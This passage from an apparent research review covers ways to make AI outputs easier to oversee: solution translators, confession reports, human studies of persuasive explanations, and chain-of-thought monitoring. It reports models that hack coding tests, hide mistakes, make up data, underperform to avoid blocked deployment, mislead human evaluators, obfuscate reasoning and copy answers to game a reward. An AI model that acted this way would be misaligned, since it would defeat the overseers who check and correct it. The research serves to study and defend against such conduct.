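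Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether reasoning was correct. In maths, the judges' error flags were more often right when the reasoning came from a model with higher transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for the models' own errors. For GPT-OSS-120B, the judges' F1 score, which falls when they miss errors or flag correct reasoning, was 0.83 on planted errors but only 0.47 on the model's own. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85.

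In science, transfer utility predicted nothing after controlling for length, probably because the small judges lacked the necessary facts. All these results are correlations across a dozen models, so they don't show that training a model for transfer utility would make its errors easier to catch. Training with ordinary reward models is unlikely to improve transfer utility by accident, since the reward models' scores were almost unrelated to it on problems that every model solved.

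### A separate translator

Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn hard-to-read working into a clear solution. Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They trained a *solver*, based on the small model Llama-2-7B-chat, solely to get answers right, and then froze it. A *translator* rewrites the solver's working step by step for a verifier.

The translator has two roles. In the *faithful* role, it must keep the solver's answer. In the *sneaky* role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one, either by following the solver's reasoning or by inventing its own flawed solution. Training alternates between the two players, as in the ordinary prover-verifier game, and runs for eight rounds.

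In this game, unlike the ordinary one, the translator can do its job perfectly and the answer can still be wrong, so the reward has to cover that case. The table gives a simple reward that suits this game. Its penalty of −2 is the same size as the fixed penalties in Kim and Lee's experiments.

| Role | Solver's answer | Translation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | $75 (correct) | Keeps $75 | Verifier's score |
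| Faithful | $75 (correct) | Changes the answer | −2 |
| Faithful | $100 (incorrect) | Keeps $100 | A fixed amount, such as 0 |
| Faithful | $100 (incorrect) | Corrects it to $75 | −2 |
| Sneaky | Either | Argues for a wrong answer | Verifier's score |
| Sneaky | Either | Gives the correct answer | −2 |

Training penalises the translator even for correcting a mistake, because a translator that could change answers would become a second solver, and training it to be legible could again reduce accuracy.

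When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator shouldn't be rewarded with the verifier's score, because that would teach it to make mistakes persuasive. A fixed reward removes that incentive. A reward that fell as the verifier's score rose would also encourage the translator to make the solver's mistake obvious, although the translator could do this only if it was able to recognise the mistake.

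On school maths problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of held-out problems, so accuracy could hardly have changed. There is little evidence that the translations are easier to check, because Kim and Lee did not run a study with people.

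An example from Kim and Lee shows why such a study is needed. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The first faithful translation is long-winded but includes every step. The version from the eighth round calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives 168 as the answer, without showing that 42 + 126 = 168. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. Kim and Lee present the shorter faithful version as an improvement, but it leaves out the addition, the one step that separates the right answer from the wrong one. A single example can't establish a trend, but this one shows that a solution can suit a trained verifier without being complete enough for a person.

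The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their version of the game differs from the original. They used different models and a different training algorithm, rescaled the verifier's scores and told the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Their ordinary game kept 39% of the accuracy of correctness-only training, while Kirchner and colleagues' kept about three quarters. The gap between 57% and 22% therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a translator preserves.

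A translator avoids a loss of accuracy but requires extra computation. If each translation takes as much computation as the original solution, the tax is 100% by Leike's measure. But a developer only needs to translate outputs that someone will check, and translating one output in ten would reduce the tax to about 10%.

### Does it matter where the answer came from?

A translated solution may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. The translator could write a neat derivation of $75 even if the solver had guessed it, memorized it from its training data or found it in a leaked answer key.

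Kirchner and colleagues reply that legibility concerns whether a solution is correct, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". In the earlier example of 8,633, how the prover found the two factors doesn't matter. The reply holds whenever the overseer is asking only about the output and the text contains everything needed to answer the question. Mathematical proofs meet these conditions, as do programs that the overseer can test against a complete specification.

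The separation works less well when the overseer has to take facts on trust. A translator can arrange the steps of a chemistry argument clearly, but a judge without the relevant chemistry knowledge still can't tell whether the premises are true. Some conclusions have no useful written justification. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain to others.

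The reply fails when the overseer is asking about the model's conduct. If a purchasing agent recommends one of two acceptable suppliers, a translator could write a sound case for either, so its text wouldn't reveal whether the agent had a concealed reason for its choice. Likewise, a translator's explanation of a working program wouldn't reveal that a coding agent had produced it by copying files it had no permission to read.

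Translation can also remove useful warnings. If the solver contradicted itself three times before settling on $100, an overseer reading its working would have good reason to doubt the answer, but a tidy translation would hide the contradictions. A developer can limit this problem by keeping the original working for a separate monitor, which also avoids training the solver's reasoning to score well with the verifier.

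### Reports of the model's own failures

A second output can address the model's conduct directly if it reports where the answer fell short. Models don't reliably volunteer this information. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes six cases, disclosed by OpenAI in September 2026, in which models hid mistakes or made up data. The title of Garfinkle's (2026) news report on OpenAI transcripts, *Be transparent only if asked*, quotes a rule that would keep mistakes from anyone who didn't ask. A model following such a rule might still admit its mistakes in a report that the developer requests every time.

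OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes such reports. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a *confession*. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats on a task and honestly reports it keeps the task reward and also gets a reward for the confession.

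In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The proportion of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of responses, and 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

This makes a wrong answer easy for an overseer to reject. Suppose the model writes solution C to the paint problem and adds that 1,150 ÷ 400 isn't 3.25. The overseer can check that one division instead of searching the whole solution for a flaw. C then becomes almost as easy to classify as D, the obviously wrong solution, though the answer hasn't improved.

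### Why a model would confess

The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to lie to it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually the easier way to earn the judge's reward. On a hard programming task, the model might have a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. Denying the cheating in the confession might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can show how it did so, and if that convinces the judge 90% of the time, confessing is more likely to be rewarded than lying.

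OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge missed more and more of these violations as training went on. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet the model became more honest in them and eventually admitted nearly every violation. So a judge that a model can exploit in one kind of output may still be usable for another kind. OpenAI did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in honesty came from that reward.

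The argument depends on the model being able to identify what it did wrong and prove it. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. If the model miscalculates 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and doesn't detect the error, it will report that solution C is correct, and an overseer that trusts the report will be more confident in a wrong verdict.

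It is also unclear whether the training made the model more honest or only more thorough. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the researchers found no deliberate omissions among the untrained model's errors. When Barak and colleagues compared reports from before and after a later training run, the trained model more often named the specific instruction it had broken. In one test it appeared to do worse, admitting that it gave wrong answers but often not saying that it did so because a high score would have prevented its deployment. They also point out that a fixed report format can miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

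Models that lie when questioned provide a harder test. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then gave it hidden objectives in other tasks and questioned it afterwards. Its answers identified the hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98. The original model lied and scored 0. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained AI agents to file a report while misbehaving, which reduced undetected cases from 56% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

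Even when a model's report is separate from its answer, training one can affect the other. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the method from *Spilling the Beans* caused the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training data. This is probably because the method deliberately trains the model to give wrong answers so that it has something to admit. OpenAI's method avoids this by rewarding confessions about answers that the model gives in ordinary training. The benefit of reserving part of a model's output for honest statements is also unproven. Researchers at Anthropic tried several ways of doing this, and none worked better than training the model to be more honest in general.

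## Do people judge such outputs better, or only with more assurance?

Most overseers so far have been models, and results with them may not carry over to people. In 2013, robotics researchers were already using human participants to test outputs designed to be easy to draw inferences from. For example, if a robot and a person are clearing a table together and two objects remain, the person needs to know early which one the robot is reaching for.

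### Robots that show where they are going

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Their experiments supported the claim that the two can conflict.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned legibility into an objective that a robot can maximise. Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. Let C be the cost of a path, so that predictability is exp(−C), and let V_G(x) be the lowest possible cost of reaching goal G from point x. When the robot has moved from S to Q, the observer's probability for G is proportional to

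P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − C[path so far] − V_G(Q))

The exponent is the cost that this route would waste if G were the goal, with a minus sign. The observer therefore favours the goal for which the movement so far is least wasteful. Legibility is the probability of the true goal, averaged over the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

With f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time, early moments count for more.

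Suppose one object is 3 units to the left and 4 ahead, the other is 3 to the right and 4 ahead, and cost is distance. The robot's goal is the right-hand object. If it moves one unit straight towards that object, reaching the left-hand one would now involve a detour of 0.82 units, and the observer gives the right-hand object a probability of 0.69. Moving one unit directly sideways instead is less efficient but makes the goal clearer, because the detours are 0.47 units for the right-hand object and 1.66 for the left-hand one, which raises the probability to 0.77.

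This objective resembles the signed margin because it rewards confidence only in the true goal. The same mathematics would produce misleading movements if a false goal replaced the true one, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends it to deception.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that in some scenes with two goals, the formula rewards exaggeration without limit, so a wider swing always scores higher, however strange it looks. Real observers eventually stop comparing the two goals and wonder if the robot is malfunctioning. The researchers therefore required C to stay below a cap β. The cap works much like the KL penalty on a generator, but it limits the distance from what the observer expects instead of the distance from the model's earlier behavior.

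The first study tested seven caps on 320 people, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, though the formula's value kept rising. In a second study, 90 people saw only the first half of the movement. Their success rate and confidence were both higher at β = 40 than for the most predictable path or at β = 320. At 320, more people believed the robot was heading for neither goal.

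Too much optimisation made people less accurate, but also less sure of their judgements. Overseers can cope with that kind of failure, because they can ask for help when they are unsure.

### Approval without correctness

Persuasive text may make people less accurate and more confident. Researchers studying this need to distinguish *accuracy* (the share of verdicts that are right), *confidence* (how sure people are), and the *match* between them (whether people are right more often when they are surer).

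In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using substitutes for human approval as the reward. They then had people judge outputs from before and after training, and measured the judges' accuracy and, less reliably, their confidence. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

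The reading task used two reward models, one trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and the other trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
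| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The student evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The later model invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the students thought of. Wen and colleagues also trained a control model on correctness itself, and it misled people far less often when it was wrong.

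After the model was trained, evaluators also accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence. But the payment scheme discouraged them from saying they were unsure. For each program, a fully confident verdict earned them $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while saying they were unsure earned $2. Even someone guessing at random would earn more by claiming certainty, $5 on average. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these answers as true probabilities, so the study can't show how well confidence matched accuracy.

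A later attempt to build on the study cast doubt on whether its training was typical. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. In their rerun, that model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because it couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers, training could reward only persuasiveness.

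Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again, as in the original study, but kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall. Part of the original decline may therefore have come from the older model or the lack of reasoning. Members of the original team defended their design as realistic in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their findings, arguing that people short of time can't check long documents either.

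The dispute is about what causes misleading outputs, not whether people were misled. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests the incentive matters most when the overseer lacks the evidence to recognise a correct answer. Their finding affects the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

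### Longer explanations and surer readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured all three quantities. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. They compared these probabilities with the answers' actual correctness in two ways. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated probabilities and the share of answers that were correct. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

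With ordinary explanations, people's discrimination was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same answers. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident, but discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference between the two.

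Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" when that probability was low. In those cases people were better calibrated and better at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Participants had little independent knowledge. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they changed it they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

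Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones helps overseers even when they have no idea what the right answer is. They can reject or escalate a doubtful answer, whereas a person answering the question has to replace it with a better one.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of wrong advice

Older work on explanations found a similar separation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. When they also saw the words behind the recommendation highlighted, they were right 88% of the time.

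That small change combined two larger ones. Explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on beer reviews and law school questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes unaided, explanations improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong. The study measured accuracy and agreement with the AI, but not how sure people were of their own verdicts.

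*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also measured confidence. In this preregistered experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model that was right half the time. They agreed with the model very often when it was wrong, because the questions were ones that most people in a pilot had got wrong.

| What the model provided | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence in own answer when it was wrong (1–7) |
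|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Yet when the model was wrong, explanations and sources each raised confidence by about half a point, so a developer who measured only confidence couldn't have told that sources helped and explanations did harm. The benefit of sources also depends on their quality, and these were real and mostly accurate. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent, so training a generator to sound coherent could remove a useful warning.

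One possible remedy is to show people arguments both for and against an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people exam problems too hard for them to solve, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument in favour, 55% with the model's full reasoning and 47% with arguments for and against. Each group had only 25 people and gave about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so chance could explain the six-point difference between seeing no explanation and seeing both arguments. Bansal and colleagues found no significant benefit from explaining two possible answers.

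An AI's tone can affect how critically people check its reasoning without affecting how much they trust it. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about moral situations, some of it with a planted flaw. People flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps, and also flagged 15.5% of sound reasoning. Compared with a neutral tone, confident wording lowered the odds that people flagged an error by about 39%, but their agreement with the verdict and stated trust in the system hardly changed. A survey of reviewers' trust would therefore not detect the effect.

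The low figure for missing steps is worrying because some methods can teach a model to leave steps out, as Kim and Lee's translator did in the library example.

### What a trial with human overseers should measure

A trial of confidence training should give the same problems to three versions of a generator: one from before the training, one from after it, and one trained only for correctness. Without the third version, reviewers might judge better only because the generator had become more accurate. The developer should assign outputs to reviewers at random, hide which version wrote each one, and never show a reviewer the same problem twice. Wen and colleagues took the last two precautions.

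The test problems have to be hard enough for reviewers to make mistakes. *ReTrace* (2025) tested new ways of displaying a model's reasoning, but people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the plain text, so a better display could improve their accuracy by almost nothing. Planting errors guarantees some difficult cases. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. But planted errors can't replace the generator's own, because training may favour the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

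The developer should also report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs. Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of all outputs, whether right or wrong, and after training accepts 80%. If 90% of outputs are correct, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 66% to 74%, even though the reviewer is no better at telling right from wrong.

To measure how well reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy, the trial has to pay them for honest probabilities. One suitable rule pays 1 − (s − c)² dollars, where s is the reviewer's stated probability that the output is correct and c is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A reviewer who believes the probability is 0.7 expects $0.79 from saying so and $0.70 from claiming to be certain it is correct.

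Reviewers should also be free to escalate cases and finish early. The 45-second limit in Kirchner and colleagues' main study kept conditions equal, but a time limit can hide differences in difficulty. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. The invented results below, for 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, show why a trial needs several measures.

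| | Before training | After, better judgement | After, only more assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 55 | 80 | 80 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Cases escalated | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Average time per output | 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average confidence in verdicts | 77% | 91% | 91% |
| Verdicts that are right | 77% | 91% | 74% |

Whether training the model helps reviewers judge better or only makes them more confident, they work faster, escalate less, feel surer and accept more correct outputs. The two cases differ in how many incorrect outputs reviewers accept, and in the gap between their confidence and the share of their verdicts that are right.

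Measuring false acceptances also takes a lot of checking. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false acceptance rate from 20% to 30%, a trial needs about 290 independent verdicts on incorrect outputs for each version of the generator. If 5% of a generator's outputs are wrong, finding 290 different incorrect outputs means checking about 5,800 outputs with a method more reliable than the reviewers.

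## Can a model's reasoning be trained so that a monitor reads it correctly?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Developers use other models, called monitors, to check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, such as a coding agent planning to cheat on its tests. Monitors differ from other overseers because they read text that the model wrote to help itself rather than to convince anyone. Training can make that text more or less revealing, depending on what the developer rewards.

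### Why written reasoning is evidence

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. First, models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it produces the next token. Any longer chain of steps has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. A model planning something complicated, such as copying itself to another computer unnoticed, would probably have to write down part of the plan. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't have to, though this habit is less dependable.

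Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will find evidence of harm in the model's reasoning. A model can write harmless reasoning while the decisive step happens in its internal activations, and some harmful actions require little reasoning.

Still, reasoning can be much better evidence than behaviour alone. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger, leading OpenAI model during training, when it had discovered two ways to get past coding tests without doing the work. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases from the model's reasoning and actions, but only 60% from its actions alone. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs.

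According to Baker and colleagues, a monitor can fail either because the reasoning lacks the relevant information or because the information is in a form the monitor can't read, as when a model reasons in French and the monitor can process only English.

### Three rewards for reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare three rewards that a developer could add to the reward for completing the task:

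- a reward for a *clean verdict*, which pays when the monitor reports no cheating
- a reward for a *correct verdict*, which pays +1 when the monitor's verdict matches the truth and −1 when it doesn't
- a reward for *informative reasoning*, which pays more the better the reasoning predicts the output, whatever the monitor thinks

| What the model does | Monitor's verdict | Clean verdict | Correct verdict | Informative reasoning |
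|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and explains how | Clean | Paid | +1 | High |
| Cheats and explains how | Cheating | Not paid | +1 | High |
| Cheats after describing honest work | Clean | Paid | −1 | Low |

The clean-verdict reward has the same weakness as rewarding an overseer's score, because it is equally high for honest work and hidden cheating. The correct-verdict reward is a coarse version of the signed margin, so it requires labels and is as high for open cheating as for honest work. Open cheating also receives the reward for informative reasoning, but that reward requires neither labels nor a monitor.

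### How much reasoning can help a monitor

Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats. The *mutual information* I(Y; Z | X) is the average amount by which the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ accuracy gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

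The accuracy gain is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt.

Suppose half of a model's programs cheat and the prompts give no clue which. When the reasoning hints at cheating, 60% of the programs cheat, and when it doesn't, 40% do. Reading the reasoning raises a monitor's best possible accuracy from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020 nats, so the bound allows a gain of up to 20 points, twice the actual gain. If the reasoning always revealed the truth, the bound would be 118 points, which is too large to limit anything. The bound is therefore most useful for showing that a monitor can't gain much from reasoning that carries almost no information about Y.

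Developers seldom know in advance which kind of misbehaviour will matter. Anwar and colleagues therefore reward information about the whole output, which has two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The last term covers everything about the output that is unrelated to Y. For example, reasoning that determines a program's variable names raises the total without helping anyone find cheating. The total must be above zero for a monitor to benefit from the reasoning, but a high total doesn't guarantee a benefit.

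Real monitors also fall short of the best possible one. A monitor may misread what the model is about to do, or read it correctly but misjudge whether it is cheating. Anwar and colleagues expect misjudgement to be the larger problem with current models.

### Estimating the information

To estimate the information in a piece of reasoning, Anwar and colleagues have the model make 16 attempts at the same prompt. For attempt i, with reasoning zᵢ and output oᵢ,

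estimate = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log [average over all attempts k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)]

The first term uses the probability of the output after its own reasoning, and the second uses its average probability after the reasoning from all the attempts. With four attempts, a program might have a probability of 0.80 after its own reasoning and 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the estimate is log(0.80/0.25) = 1.16. If the program had a probability of 0.25 after each of the four, the estimate would be zero. Generic reasoning earns no reward because it would fit any of the attempts equally well. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the output and cap the resulting reward.

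The logarithm of the Inception Score is the same kind of quantity, with an image in place of the reasoning and the image's class in place of the output. Meaningless images could raise that score. Here, only the model itself reads the reasoning, so it could in principle raise its reward by using a private code, as the selector and classifier can in rationale extraction.

### Results on three tasks

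Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In the programming task, a program earned full reward if it passed two visible tests, even if it worked only on those tests. In the maths task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean and was rewarded if the result compiled, even if the meaning had changed.

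When the model was trained on the task reward alone, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply on maths and Lean, although the reward did not depend on the reasoning. Rewarding clean verdicts made the reasoning less informative on all three tasks.

When the researchers added the information reward to the other two, the monitor stayed accurate. On programming and maths, its final accuracy was close to what the correct-verdict reward achieved with labels. The model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started in maths. On Lean it still cheated noticeably, though much less than before. Information and monitor accuracy were only weakly related on that task, which can happen because much of the information may be irrelevant to cheating.

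A language-model judge also rated the reasoning for completeness and legibility from 0 to 4, using the method of *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). The table shows the completeness ratings.

| Reward | Programming | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and clean verdicts | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, clean verdicts and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

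The information reward gave the highest ratings on every task. But rewarding clean verdicts also raised ratings on programming and maths, even as the monitor got worse at detecting cheating. Legibility was above 3.9 throughout. So a judge can find reasoning clear and fairly complete even when it is a poor guide to what the model does.

### When the model knows about the reward

A model could raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning, which would make the output predictable without showing how the model reached it. To test for this, Anwar and colleagues trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on graduate-level science questions and told it about the reward in two of the three conditions.

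| What the prompt said about the reward | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Estimated information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% | 0.051 | 81.6% |
| The evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable | 55.1% | 0.064 | 91.3% |
| How the estimate works and how to exploit it | 26.0% | 0.058 | 90.0% |

The researchers conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases and still rated the reasoning as nearly complete. Copying also brings little reward if every attempt reaches the same answer. But the model copied answers far more often once it knew what the evaluator wanted, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that models may become more inclined to follow their graders as training goes on. Under the standard prompt, the model trained with the information reward was also about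 ten points less accurate than one trained on the task reward alone, which reached 91.4%. The gap disappeared in the two conditions where the model knew about the reward.

Private codes are harder to rule out. In a separate test on simple equations, the researchers used conflicting rewards, and one of five runs with a small model produced reasoning that the monitor couldn't decipher. This run had by far the highest estimated information, but the model could no longer do the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest estimating the information with a different model, such as the monitor, so that a code only the generator can decipher would get no reward. They left this for later work because it would make both estimation and training harder.

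### Repairing reasoning after training

A later study, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), uses the information estimate in a separate training stage that has no task reward, labels or monitor. It also changes the objective in two ways.

The objective now caps rewards at the 75th percentile within each group of attempts, which focuses training on the least informative reasoning. The model gains nothing by improving reasoning that is already informative, and a few very revealing attempts can't make up for many uninformative ones.

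The second change makes private codes costly. For each piece of reasoning, the researchers compare the new model's output probabilities with those of the starting model, using the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum over outputs of (new probability)² / (starting probability) − 1

They limit the average of this quantity. Suppose the starting model cheats 5% of the time after a certain passage of reasoning, and the new model cheats 90% of the time after it. The passage has become a code for cheating, and χ² is 0.81/0.05 + 0.01/0.95 − 1 ≈ 15.2, while the limits on the average in the experiments were between 0.4 and 1. A limit on the model's overall outputs wouldn't prevent this, because the model could cheat as often as before while changing which passages preceded the cheating.

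The model can still write different reasoning, either by revealing a plan that it would previously have left out or by replacing the plan with another and behaving differently. The objective rewards both equally.

One experiment partly repaired a model that had learned to keep its reasoning short, which uses fewer tokens but can leave out steps that a monitor needs. After 200 steps of training for brevity, gpt-oss-120b's score on science questions, which combines ratings for completeness and legibility, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the savings in tokens. For example, if the shorter reasoning had reduced 1,000 tokens to 500, the repaired model would use about 600. On two tests outside its training data, it recovered only 42.4% and 23.6% of the loss. These scores come from a language-model judge, and the original loss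 was small, so an experiment on detecting actual cheating is stronger evidence.

That experiment started from a programming model that cheated often and rarely showed it in its reasoning. A fixed monitor read the reasoning before and after the new training.

| | Programs that cheat | Programs that pass all tests | Cheating detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
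| Information objective only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information objective and χ² limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the χ² limit, the monitor detected more cheating but also flagged a fifth of the programs without cheats, and about two thirds of all programs failed even the visible tests. With the limit, the number of undetected cheats per 1,000 programs fell from about 851 to 167. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less. If it had kept cheating as often as before, the better detection would have left about 540 undetected. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

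The training also helped models that nobody had deliberately damaged. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three safety benchmarks and had two monitors predict from part of the model's reasoning whether its response would be safe. Both monitors improved on all three benchmarks, although neither was used in the training. On one benchmark, the weaker monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. The researchers have not yet tested whether these gains persist after further training or under pressure to evade the monitor.

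### How much of the behaviour did the monitor explain?

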